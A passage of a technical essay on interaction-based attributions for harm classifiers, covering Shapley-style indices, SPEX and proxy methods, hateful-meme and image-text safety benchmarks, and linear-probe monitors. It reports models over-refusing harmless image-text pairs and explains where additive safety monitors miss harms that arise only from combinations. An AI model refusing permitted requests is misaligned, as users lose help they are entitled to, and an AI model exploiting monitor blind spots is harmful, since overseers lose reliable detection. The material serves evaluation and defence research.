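Only the Möbius coefficients show directly that the harm needs all three facts. The other rows could suggest that each pair causes a third or a half of the harm, but no pair causes any on its own. The negative values for single parts offset the credit that the pairs received for an interaction among three parts. They don't mean that a fact makes the text safer. The last two rows are the same only because there are three parts. For a harm that needs four, n-Shapley values give each pair 1/3 and each single part −1/4, while Faith-Shap gives 3/10 and −1/5.

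Dhamdhere and colleagues criticize the Grabisch-Roubens index with a related example. Three parts each add 1 to the score, and all three together add a further c. Shapley-Taylor gives each part 1 and each pair c/3. Grabisch-Roubens gives each pair c/2, so the three pairs receive 1.5c in total, although the interaction is only c. n-Shapley values subtract half of each pair's value from the Shapley values of its two parts, which leaves each part with a main effect of 1 − c/6. The paper prints 1 − c/3, which does not follow from its formula. If c is 12, each part appears to reduce harm by 1, although it increases harm by 1 on its own.

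The Grabisch-Roubens index can also be 0 for parts that do interact. In the accumulation example, any seven of the eight messages cross the threshold. When only the verdict is scored, the interaction between two messages depends on how many of the other six are present. If five are present, both messages are needed to cross the threshold, so the interaction is +1. If all six are present, either message is enough, so the interaction is −1. If fewer than five are present, there is no interaction. The index gives the first two cases equal weight, so every pair gets exactly 0. Shapley-Taylor gives each of the 28 pairs 1/28.

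Tsai and colleagues give a counterexample to Shapley-Taylor. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1, but every pair loses 0.2 through poor cooperation, so the full team achieves 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. Because one person alone also achieves 0, Shapley-Taylor gives every person and every pair a value of 0. Faith-Shap gives about 0.95 to each person and −0.19 to each pair, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to build the example.

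Shapley-Taylor's values for small groups can be interpreted directly, which is an advantage when investigating harm. For example, if it covers groups of up to three parts, a pair's value is the interaction of those two parts with nothing else present. Faith-Shap is more useful for predicting the classifier's output when some parts are missing.

### The cost of scoring every subset

Exact values for any of these indices generally require a score for every subset of words, or about 10³⁰ classifier runs for 100 words. Sampling random word orders gives usable estimates of Shapley values, but 100 words also have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples whose interactions would need estimating. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) reports that earlier tools for computing interactions could handle only about 20 inputs.

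SPEX handles about 1,000 words. It relies on *sparsity*, meaning that a few interactions usually account for most of a language model's behaviour on a given text. To find these interactions, it replaces many different combinations of words with a placeholder and records the model's score each time.

Kang and colleagues describe the scores with *Fourier coefficients* instead of Möbius coefficients:

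F(T) = the average, over all subsets S, of (−1)^(number of parts that S and T share) × v(S).

The reason is that noise affects Möbius coefficients more than Fourier coefficients. The Möbius coefficient of ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 scores, so if each score has an independent random error of 0.01, the coefficient has a typical error of 0.32. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so random errors tend to cancel. Once the large Fourier coefficients are known, simple formulas convert them into Shapley values or any of the indices above.

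The search borrows from digital communications:

1. SPEX chooses the patterns of missing words so that the Fourier coefficients fall into 256 groups, and the scores reveal the sum of each group. It does this three times with different groupings.
2. Because few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient.
3. SPEX shifts the patterns in a planned way. Each shift flips the signs of some coefficients, and the sequence of flips identifies the words that belong to the large one. An error-correcting code makes this work even when small coefficients blur the signal.
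4. SPEX subtracts the coefficient it has found from the other sums and repeats the search.

This takes 21,504 scores for 12 to 36 inputs and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992 inputs. For 14 inputs or fewer, scoring every subset takes fewer scores.

### How well a few interactions predict the scores

Kang and colleagues measure *faithfulness*, or how well an explanation predicts the model's scores on 10,000 random subsets of the input. A perfect explanation gets 1, and one that always predicts the average score gets 0. They tested a sentiment classifier on film reviews and a small Llama model on two sets of reading questions: DROP, which requires steps such as counting and adding, and HotpotQA, which requires facts from several sentences.

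| Material | Number of parts | SPEX | Best additive method | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

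The column for additive methods roughly measures how additive each model is around a given text. By this measure, sentiment is about two-thirds additive. Short HotpotQA questions are much less additive, as expected when an answer depends on several sentences at once. None of the material concerns harm, so the figures for a guard model could be quite different.

The negative numbers for SHAP mean that its predictions are worse than a constant. Kang and colleagues do not find this surprising, since Shapley values are designed to sum to the score of the complete text, not to predict the scores of its parts. The random subsets contain about half of the words, and Shapley values give the least weight to subsets of that size.

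HotpotQA also allows a check against human judgement, because annotators marked the sentences needed for each answer. SPEX's ten strongest interactions matched these sentences better than those of two other indices, regardless of how many scores were available. In one text of 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

SPEX can also help explain mistakes. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. A harm classifier that reacts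 to a familiar combination of words could fail in the same way, and single-word scores would point to the wrong cause.

### Cheaper searches with proxy models

Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold by training a *proxy*, a faster model that imitates the large one on a single text. The proxy is a collection of decision trees fitted to the scores of random subsets. The method then extracts the proxy's Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set. Across four datasets, the method was roughly 15 to 25% more faithful than an additive regression.

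Decision trees suit the task because large interactions tend to be *hierarchical*. If a group has a large Fourier coefficient, the groups formed by removing one of its members usually do too. Butler and colleagues found this in over 80% of cases, based on 20 texts from a sentiment task and 20 image-caption pairs.

The AND pattern is hierarchical in this sense, with Fourier coefficients of 1/4 for the pair and −1/4 for each part, but the exactly-one pattern is not, because its coefficients are −1/2 for the pair and 0 for each part. A tree splits on the single most informative part at each step, so it can easily miss a pattern in which neither part is informative alone. Geneticists find these pure interactions the hardest to detect.

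Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that ProxySPEX returns the proxy's interactions, which may differ from the model's. Their method, ProxySHAP, computes the indices of a tree proxy exactly. Because the indices are linear, it can then correct them by adding estimated indices of the proxy's errors. On 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had a lower error than ProxySPEX and a leading regression method, often by a factor of ten or more. The correction helps mainly with fewer than 30 parts, because its random error grows quickly with the number of parts and the size of the groups. Without the correction, ProxySHAP works for more than 1,000 parts.

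Many of those datasets were tabular, and the models being explained were themselves built from decision trees, which may favour a tree proxy. But ProxySHAP also kept its advantage on image and language models.

Heidari and colleagues use a different proxy, a *tensor network*, which stores a very large table of coefficients as a chain or tree of small tables. Shapley values depend only on totals for each subset size, and n well-chosen evaluations of the proxy recover those totals. On tabular data, their method was 25 to 1,000 times faster than the regression method at similar accuracy.

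They also prove that if the proxy's score is within ε of the model's score for every subset, each Shapley value is within 2ε of the model's and each interaction among k parts is within 2ᵏε. With an error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the interaction for a pair could be off by as much as 0.2, and for a group of four by 0.8. The bound holds only if the proxy is accurate on every subset, which a low average error on random subsets does not guarantee.

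The way random subsets are chosen strongly affects how often rare combinations appear. ProxySPEX includes each part with a probability of one half. If a harm needs ten particular words out of 100, only one subset in 1,024 contains all ten, or about five of the 5,300 subsets in the method's largest setting. ProxySHAP normally makes every subset size equally likely, so about one subset in 11 contains all ten words. A tester looking for harms that need many parts should therefore sample many nearly complete subsets.

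### Explanations of harm classifiers

Interaction indices can detect how words modify each other. Dhamdhere and colleagues examined a sentiment classifier on a hundred film reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction between the negation and "disappointed" made up 78% of the total change in score. To save time, they tested for interactions only among the words with the largest individual attributions. This filter can discard words that matter only in combination, as similar filters can in genetics.

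Most studies of harm classifiers still use single-word scores. *Beyond Accuracy* compares SHAP with *Integrated Gradients*, which adds up the classifier's sensitivity to each word as the input changes gradually from a blank baseline to the actual text. The classifier was right on 94% of 4,000 test comments, but it caught only 196 of the 316 toxic ones and flagged 118 harmless ones. SHAP concentrated the credit on a few explicit words, while Integrated Gradients spread it widely. In one harmless comment, Integrated Gradients scored "war" at 0.195, "to" at 0.165 and "http" at 0.087.

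Both methods are efficient by construction, meaning that their contributions sum to the same kind of total, but they still explain a decision differently. For toxic comments that the classifier missed, the attributions were weak and diffuse. They would show a moderator that no word stood out, but not whether the insult lay in a combination of words that the classifier failed to detect. The evidence is a small set of selected comments, and the study does not measure which method describes the classifier more faithfully.

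Another approach is to train the classifier to mark the words that justify its label, as Islam and Surdeanu (2026) did with a guard model in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. They had no human word labels, so they asked GPT-4o mini two leading questions about each request, why it is safe and why it is unsafe. They kept the words it named only if its answers rejected the false premise and accepted the true one.

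The guard model reads each word in context. In Islam and Surdeanu's example, "kill" is harmful in a question about killing someone but harmless in one about killing a computer process. The largest version scored 87.7 on one benchmark, against 88.9 for a guard model with 23 times as many parameters. They also report that the marked words faithfully reflect the model's decisions.

Even so, if the model marks two words, the marks do not show whether either word alone would make the request unsafe or whether it takes both. To find out, someone still has to score the request with each word removed and with both removed.

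### Deleted words make unnatural text

All of these methods score texts with parts missing, and critics object that such texts may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. For example, removing "mix" from "never mix bleach and ammonia" leaves "never bleach and ammonia". An interaction computed from that text's score could reflect the classifier's error on unfamiliar input rather than harm.

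One remedy, which Enouen and Liu adopt, is to fill the gap with values that fit the remaining inputs. This keeps the text realistic but changes what the interaction measures. Suppose half of the texts in a collection contain both cleaning tips and score 10, and the other half contain neither and score 0. The tips always appear together, so the expected score is 10 given either tip or both, and 5 with no information. The interaction is then 10 − 10 − 10 + 5 = −5, whereas computing it by deleting the tips gives +8.

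The +8 describes what the tips do together, and the −5 describes how much one tip reveals about the other in that collection. Sarpong and Commey note that replacing inputs at random and replacing them with fitting values give the same Shapley values in general only if the inputs are independent, which words in a sentence never are. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend that researchers report the assumptions behind each attribution.

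The objection is weaker if the question is how a classifier behaves, because the classifier still scores strange texts and users do send them. It is also weaker for larger parts, since a conversation with one message removed often still reads naturally. It is strongest when someone uses single-word deletions to draw conclusions about harm itself.

### Substitution or switching off

Two parts can have a negative interaction either because they substitute for each other or because one cancels the other's harm. If two messages reveal the same dangerous fact, the harm score is 0 with neither message and 1 with either or both. If a warning cancels the harm of a dangerous instruction, the score is 1 for the instruction alone and 0 for the warning alone, both or neither. The interaction is −1 in both cases, but deleting one of the two messages leaves the score at 1, while deleting the warning raises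 it from 0 to 1.

Using artificial functions with known answers, Oh tested whether interaction values alone can separate the two cases and found an accuracy of 0. Oh's alternative also uses the effect of the part by itself and the effect of everything else without it. When the context weakens a part's effect, the part is "redundant" if the other parts reproduce at least half of what was lost and "gated" if they don't. In the example, each of the two messages loses an effect of 1 when the other is present, and the other message supplies an effect of 1, so both are redundant. The instruction also loses an effect of 1, but the warning alone supplies 0, so the instruction is gated.

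These labels were right in 74 to 76% of such cases. Oh got similar results overall by applying the same rules to Shapley interaction values together with the attribution of the remaining inputs, so existing indices can supply the missing information. Both versions depend on a threshold for the smallest effect that counts, and Oh tested them on tables rather than text.

With only two parts, the labels are unnecessary because the four scores show the difference. The Shapley values also show it in this example: they are 1/2 and 1/2 for the substitutes, but 1/2 and −1/2 for the instruction and the warning. With many parts, averages over contexts can mix the two meanings, since a second copy of an instruction may be redundant in one context and gated by a warning in another. A moderator should therefore score the text without a part before deleting that part because of a negative interaction.

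## Harm that arises from an image and a text together

An image with a caption is about the simplest realistic material for testing whether harm is additive, because it has only two parts and either is easy to swap. After a swap, the result is usually still something a person might post, whereas deleting a word from a sentence often leaves nonsense. Two images and two captions make four pairs, and the verdicts on those four can be enough to rule out every additive harm score.

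### Memes with one half replaced

Researchers at Facebook built a dataset of 10,000 memes around the idea that replacing a meme's image or text can make it harmless. In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) explain this with mild insults instead of real hate speech. The words "love the way you smell today" are friendly and a picture of a skunk is inoffensive, but together they are mean. Replacing the skunk with roses makes the meme harmless, as does keeping the skunk and changing the words to "skunks have a very particular smell". They call such replacements *benign confounders*.

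To make the real dataset, annotators used licensed stock photos to rebuild memes from public social media groups, and rated how hateful the rebuilt memes were. For each hateful meme, they looked for the smallest change to the image or the text that would make it harmless. They had already removed memes with slurs, which are hateful regardless of the image.

A classifier that reads only the text gives the skunk meme and the roses meme the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. But an ideal text-only classifier could still reach about 80% accuracy on the test set. In that set, 40% of the memes are hateful only as a combination, 10% are hateful because of the image or the text alone, 20% are confounders with a replaced image, 20% are confounders with a replaced text, and 10% are unrelated harmless memes. The ideal classifier would have to fail only on the 20% that put a hateful meme's text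 on a new image. The text-only classifier that Kiela and colleagues trained reached 62.8%.

An additive classifier, which scores the image and the text separately and adds the scores, can judge the skunk memes correctly. If the friendly text and the skunk each score one point, only the mean meme scores two. Most cases in which replacing either half can make the meme harmless follow this AND pattern, where the harm requires both halves.

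In another example from Kiela and colleagues, "Look how many people love you" is mean over a picture of a tumbleweed and kind over a picture of a crowd, while "Look how many people hate you" is harmless over the tumbleweed. They leave out the fourth combination, "hate you" over the crowd, which is mean. Replacing the tumbleweed with the crowd makes the first text kinder and the second meaner, so no separate scores for image and text can add up to the right result for all four memes. But the method for finding confounders does not require the fourth meme, so an additive classifier can still solve a dataset on which every classifier that reads only the image or only the text fails.

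| Classifier | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image only | 52.7% |
| Text only | 62.8% |
| Average of the image score and the text score | 63.2% |
| Best model that reads both together | 69.5% |
| People | 84.7% |

The average in the third row is additive, and it barely improves on the text alone. The best joint model gains another six points. Interactions could explain that gain, but so could the model's different design or its different earlier training. Another model processed the image and text features together, so it could in principle have learned interactions, but it reached only 61.5%.

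### Removing the interactions from a trained classifier

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, avoid comparing different models. They take one trained classifier, remove its interactions and measure how much worse it becomes. Their method, EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection), replaces the score of each pair with

the text's average score over all images + the image's average score over all texts − the average score of all pairings.

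(One displayed version of the formula adds the last term, but their algorithm and their worked example subtract it.)

Suppose a classifier gives the invented scores in the third column below and flags anything above 0.5. Each set of four memes has its own projection.

| Text | Image | Classifier's score | Additive projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "love the way you smell" | skunk | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| "love the way you smell" | roses | 0.10 | 0.25 |
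| "a very particular smell" | skunk | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| "a very particular smell" | roses | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| "how many people love you" | tumbleweed | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| "how many people love you" | crowd | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| "how many people hate you" | tumbleweed | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| "how many people hate you" | crowd | 0.90 | 0.55 |

For the first tumbleweed meme, the scores with its text average 0.50, the scores with its image average 0.60, and all four pairings average 0.55, so the projection is 0.50 + 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.55. With two texts and two images, the projection moves every score by a quarter of the interaction. The interaction among the skunk memes is 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.20 + 0.00 = 0.60, so the scores move by 0.15 and no verdict changes. The interaction among the tumbleweed memes is 1.40, so the scores move by 0.35 and the projection wrongly flags "hate you" over the tumbleweed.

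Hessel and Lee prove that no additive function comes closer to the classifier's scores than their projection, measured by squared error over all pairings. Computing the projection requires the classifier to score every text with every image, including pairs that nobody posted. For 500 memes, this takes 250,000 runs.

The method detects interactions where they must exist. On an artificial task that can't be solved without interactions, it reduced the accuracy of two nearly perfect classifiers to chance. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images designed so that neither the question nor the image alone is enough to find the answer, it reduced accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%.

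They then applied it to seven tasks that nobody had balanced in this way. The measures differ between rows, but higher is always better.

| Task | Additive model trained as such | Best model with interactions | Its additive projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of Instagram posts | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Instagram, semiotic relation of image and text | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Instagram, contextual relation of image and text | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
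| Role of the image in a tweet | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Popularity of Reddit posts | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Sentiment of tweets, 600 pairs | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Sentiment of tweets, 4,000 pairs | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

Performance dropped noticeably only on the fourth task. In the last row, the interactive model beat the additive one by almost five points, but its projection kept nearly all of that gain, so the model had mainly learned better separate scores for the images and the texts. A researcher who compared only the interactive and additive models would have credited the interactions.

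None of this makes the tasks themselves additive, as Hessel and Lee stress. The models may have needed more data to learn the interactions, or better ways of reading the image and the text. Additive functions also quickly become inadequate as inputs gain features. If the image and the text each have one yes-or-no feature, an additive score can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules. The exceptions are the rule that exactly one of the two features is present and the opposite of that rule. With three features in each, Hessel and Lee sampled more than five million random logical rules and found none that an additive score could fit perfectly.

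None of the seven tasks is about harm. Even if one were, a small average loss would be weak reassurance, because average accuracy can hide failures on rare combinations of image and text.

### Information that only the pair contains

*Partial information decomposition* measures what the halves reveal about a label instead of what a classifier does with them. Williams and Beer introduced it in 2010, and Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, adapted it to large collections of images, text and other data. It divides the information about a label, measured in bits, into four amounts:

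- *redundant* information R, which either half provides
- *unique* information U₁, which only the image provides
- unique information U₂, which only the text provides
- *synergy* S, which is available only to someone who reads both.

The amounts have to satisfy three equations:

R + U₁ = information from the image alone

R + U₂ = information from the text alone

R + U₁ + U₂ + S = information from both.

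Suppose half of all images and, independently, half of all texts have some suspicious feature, and a pair is harmful exactly when both its image and its text do. A quarter of the pairs are then harmful, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label. Reading both the image and the text removes all of it. If the image has no suspicious feature, the pair is certainly harmless. If it has one, the pair is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Reading only the image therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so the image alone provides 0.31 bits of information about the label. The text alone provides the same amount.

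The equations now give S = R + 0.19 but do not determine R, so every version of the method needs a further definition, and the choice affects the result. Liang and colleagues use the one in *Quantifying unique information* (2013), which assumes that R, U₁ and U₂ depend only on how each half relates to the label, regardless of which images and texts occur together. In another collection, suspicious images could always come with suspicious texts, and half of those pairs could be harmful. Each half would relate to the label exactly as before, but reading both would reveal only 0.31 bits, the same as reading one. The synergy of the original collection is the information it provides beyond this minimum, 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.5 bits.

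*A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) also gets 0.31 bits of redundancy for this label, but only 0.12 with an earlier measure by Griffith and colleagues. Using the lower value reduces the synergy from 0.50 to 0.31 bits, even though the pairs and labels are the same.

| Label | Definition | R | U₁ | U₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful if both halves are suspicious | 2013 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
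| The same | Griffith and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Harmful if at least one half is suspicious | 2013 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Harmful if exactly one half is suspicious | any without negative amounts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Number of suspicious halves (0, 1 or 2) | 2013 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The "exactly one" label has only one possible decomposition if no amount is negative. Neither half alone gives any information about the label, so R, U₁ and U₂ must be 0 and the whole bit is synergy.

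Synergy measures the need to read both halves, not whether their effects add up, so it is not a reliable test of additivity. In the last row, the number of suspicious halves is an additive score, yet it has one bit of synergy because knowing the total requires reading both halves. The first and third rows are identical, although one label has a positive interaction and the other a negative one.

An older measure avoids the choice of definition by giving only synergy minus redundancy, which is 0.19 bits for the AND label, according to *Multivariate information measures* (2011). Its drawback is that large amounts of both can cancel out.

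The dispute over the definition has lasted since 2010. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. Much of the disagreement goes back to one small example. Suppose the label records whether the image is suspicious and whether the text is, and the two are independent. Williams and Beer's original measure gives one bit of redundancy. Critics objected that the redundancy should be zero because the image and text provide the same amount of information but about different things. Some defenders of a non-zero value reply that the label is one of four outcomes, which could be called A, B, C and D, and that those names don't indicate which outcome concerns the image.

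No definition can satisfy everyone, as Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, have proved. They consider three properties that ordinary information has:

- No amount is negative.
- Renaming the outcomes changes nothing.
- Information about a two-part label equals the information about its first part plus the information about its second part once the first is known.

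No decomposition can have all three. A report that some share of harm is "synergistic" therefore means little unless it names the definition.

Estimating these amounts for real images and texts is also a practical problem. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Fusion Interactions*, had some people label only one half of each pair, others only the other half, and others both, and calculated the decomposition from the three sets of labels. They tried this on sentiment, humour, sarcasm and questions about images. Safety researchers have since collected the same three kinds of labels for harm.

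### Harmful meaning that leaks into the text

A model can sometimes pass an image-text safety test without using the images. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that *vision-language models* (language models that also accept images) did surprisingly well on such tests after safety training on text alone. Their proposed explanation is *visual leakage*, in which the question already describes what makes the image dangerous. For example, one test pairs a gambling scene with a question that mentions an online gambling site.

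Hu and colleagues measured leakage by having a guard model judge each image-text pair and then its text alone. In the SafeBench dataset, the model judged 54.80% of the pairs unsafe and 54.40% of the texts unsafe on their own. The gap was below one percentage point in all four datasets examined. A judge that mostly ignored images would also produce a small gap, so the result depends on the guard model as well as on the datasets. Hu and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o as judge.

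That objection applies less to their training experiments, in which they trained models to be safer using either text alone or image-text pairs. They then measured the share of harmful requests that the models refused or answered safely.

| Model and training | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no safety training | 50.6% | 25.3% | 6.6% |
| Trained on text | 96.4% | 99.6% | 14.0% |
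| Trained on image-text pairs | 99.2% | 96.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, no safety training | 87.2% | 77.5% | 13.8% |
| Trained on text | 98.8% | 99.9% | 67.4% |
| Trained on image-text pairs | 100% | 99.2% | 78.4% |

VLSBench, the paper's own benchmark, has 2,241 image-text pairs in which the question contains no harmful wording. Training on pairs has a clear advantage on this benchmark, but text-only training still accounts for 54 of the 65 points by which Qwen2-VL improved. The model may have become more cautious in general. VLSBench cannot test for this because every pair in it is harmful, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

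As a control, Hu and colleagues removed the images from 200 pairs. Qwen2-VL's safety rate rose from 16.0% to 29.5%, and its rate of outright refusals from 1.0% to 19.5%. The harmful part of each pair was gone, so the model could hardly have been refusing because it recognised the danger. It may have declined because the questions were about a picture it could not see. Such refusals count as safe answers, so testers who skip this control would mistake them for evidence that the model understood the danger.

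Removing the leak from the text also does not guarantee that the harm lies in the combination of image and text. Hu and colleagues say that some of their images are safe and that the information across image and text matters most. Researchers at Apple later classified the dataset's pairs as unsafe images with safe text. If they are right, a classifier given only the images could label much of the dataset correctly.

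### Seventeen patterns of image, text and pair

In VLSU, the same Apple researchers (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,187 pairs of real images and written queries. One of the researchers labelled each image, and trained annotators, usually three per pair, labelled the text and the combination. The labels are safe, unsafe and *borderline*. Borderline material concerns a harmful topic without malicious intent and deserves a helpful answer.

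The paper labels the image, the text and the pair each as safe, borderline or unsafe, which gives 27 possible patterns, of which 17 occurred. The missing ones include every pattern with an unsafe text and a safe or borderline pair, because the paper holds that an unsafe text always makes the pair unsafe. The most relevant pattern here is a safe image and a safe text that are unsafe together. The paper's example is a picture of a rooftop with the words "I've always wondered what falling feels like".

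Palaskar and colleagues compared five models on each pattern. Accuracy was around 90% when the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe, but only 20 to 55% when the image and the text were each safe but the pair was unsafe. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had labelled the image and the text correctly when given each separately. These errors include harmless pairs that the model rated as more harmful than they were, so the 34% does not measure only missed harm.

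The range of 20 to 55% comes from few cases. Palaskar and colleagues report 126 comparisons between annotators for this pattern. Three annotators give three comparisons per image-text pair, so there were probably about 42 pairs. At that sample size, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The gap to 90% is too large to be due to chance, but the differences between models might be due to chance.

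Most pairs in the dataset can be labelled correctly from the text alone. Of the 2,689 unsafe pairs, 2,401 have an unsafe text, so a classifier that used only the text and labelled it as the annotators did would catch 89% of the unsafe pairs with no false alarms. Its *F1 score*, which combines the share of unsafe pairs caught with the share of flags that are correct, would be 94%, compared with 74.6% for the best of the 17 models tested and 91% for individual annotators. Low overall scores on VLSU are therefore mainly evidence that models and annotators differ on what counts as unsafe. Only the scores on the separate patterns show how well models combine the image and the text.

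The annotators' labels also make it possible to ask how additive the harm itself is. Consider this scoring rule:

- A borderline text gets 1 point and an unsafe text gets 3.
- A borderline or unsafe image gets 1 point.
- A total of 0 means that the pair is safe, 1 or 2 that it is borderline, and 3 or more that it is unsafe.

This additive rule gives the right label for about 95% of the comparisons, based on the published counts for each pattern. But it misses every unsafe pair whose text is safe or borderline, whatever the image, including pairs whose text and image are each safe on their own. These pairs make up about 12% of the comparisons on unsafe pairs.

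This result comes from a constructed dataset, and the share in real use could be much higher or lower. It also assumes that every image and every text is labelled correctly on its own, which no model achieved. Gemini 2.5, the best of six models on this task, labelled 72% of the images, 81% of the texts and 65% of the pairs correctly.

Telling a model to describe the image, then the text, then the combination helped the weaker models most. It raised GPT-4o's F1 score on the three labels from 45.8% to 54.4%, but made almost no difference to Gemini or the larger of the two Qwen models. If the main problem were a missing reasoning step, the better models should have improved too, unless they already take that step without being told.

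### Harmless pairs that look harmful

The opposite error is to reject a harmless pair because either the image or the text looks bad. Palaskar and colleagues found this error across the models in their pattern comparison. For example, the models tend to treat a neutral question about a disturbing historical photograph like a harmful request.

How often a model misjudges an image and text together depends partly on its instructions. When told to be harmless, Gemini 1.5 refused 90.8% of unsafe pairs, 62.4% of borderline ones and 34.7% of safe ones. When told to be helpful, it refused 53.9%, 10.4% and 4.6% respectively. Palaskar and colleagues conclude that the instruction moves the model's threshold for refusing without improving its judgement. That is broadly right, although the gap in refusal rates between unsafe and borderline pairs was wider when the model was told to be helpful (44 points,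 compared with 28).

Because of this error, a high catch rate on harmful pairs is hard to interpret alone. MSTS is a set of 400 pairs in which the Apple researchers classify the image and text as safe separately but unsafe together. It contains no harmless pairs. Several models flag more than 90% of it, which seems to contradict the 20 to 55% on VLSU. The accuracy and F1 scores that Palaskar and colleagues publish can be used to calculate how many harmless pairs the same models flag. The first two columns of figures below come from that calculation, which counts borderline pairs as harmless.

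| Model | Unsafe VLSU pairs flagged | Harmless VLSU pairs flagged | MSTS pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V | 97% | 87% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 72% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 80% | 22% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 19% | 89.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 27% | 69.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 19% | 49.5% |

GLM-4.1V has the best result on MSTS, but it flags nearly everything, so its catch rate isn't evidence that it interprets the image and text together. GPT-5 catches almost as many MSTS pairs as GPT-4o while flagging about a quarter as many harmless ones on VLSU. This is better evidence of joint interpretation, though the two datasets contain different material. Haiku 4.5 has the same rates as GPT-5 on VLSU but catches only half of the MSTS pairs, so a model can score well overall and still miss many harms that depend on both the image and the text.

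These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may combine images and texts better. Testing this would require many more pairs whose halves are safe separately but unsafe together than VLSU contains, along with the versions of each pair made by exchanging its image or text. Suppose two images and two texts form a crossed pattern, like the tumbleweed memes. A model that flags every pair gets two of the four right, as does one that flags none. A model that adds up separate scores for the image and the text can get at most three, so only a model that evaluates them together can get all four.

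## What safety classifiers add up and what they read together

Most safety classifiers compute a sum, but often not over the parts of a text. A probe adds up a language model's internal activations, some systems average over tokens, and others add the scores of two classifiers. Any of these classifiers can still detect that two passages are dangerous only in combination.

### What a linear probe adds

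The simplest probe design described earlier is called a *linear probe*. For a token with activations x₁ to x_D, fixed weights w₁ to w_D and a constant b, its score is

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D x_D.

This score is additive in the activations, but not necessarily in the words, because the activations reflect earlier text. For example, the activations at the word "ammonia" may depend on whether the text recommended bleach ten sentences earlier.

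A linear probe's ability to classify combinations of words therefore comes from the language model. If the activations depended only on the current word, the probe would give each word a fixed score. Averaging these scores would make the classifier purely additive, and no choice of weights would let it classify a crossed pattern correctly.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes a monitor with this problem. It uses one score for how risky the user's prompt is and another for whether the model refused. It should flag answering a risky prompt and refusing a harmless one. Swapping the two responses turns both mistakes into correct behaviour, so this is a crossed pattern. No weighted sum of the two scores can classify all four cases, but a score that also includes their product can. A weighted sum with a threshold is enough for a monitor that only has to find harmful answers, because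 a risky prompt and a compliant answer form an AND pattern.

A linear probe could also solve the harder task if the language model had already computed the combination and stored it in its activations. The LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* discusses evidence that language models do this even for the XOR of two unrelated features, which is true when exactly one of them is present. When one commenter tried to replicate the finding on a different model, probes detected each individual feature with over 90% accuracy, but the XOR with at most 75%. An additive score can also reach 75% by getting three of four equally common cases right, so this result isn't evidence of a stored combination.

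Another commenter suggested that a model represents a feature slightly differently when a second feature is present, and that a probe can use this difference to detect the combination. Such an accidental signal would probably be faint, making it a poor basis for a safety monitor.

### Combining the token scores

A probe gives every token a score, but the decision to block a text usually requires a single number. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compare six ways of getting one. For n tokens with scores s₁ to sₙ, the three simplest that use more than the last token are:

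- *Mean pooling*: (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.
- *Maximum*: the largest of the n scores.
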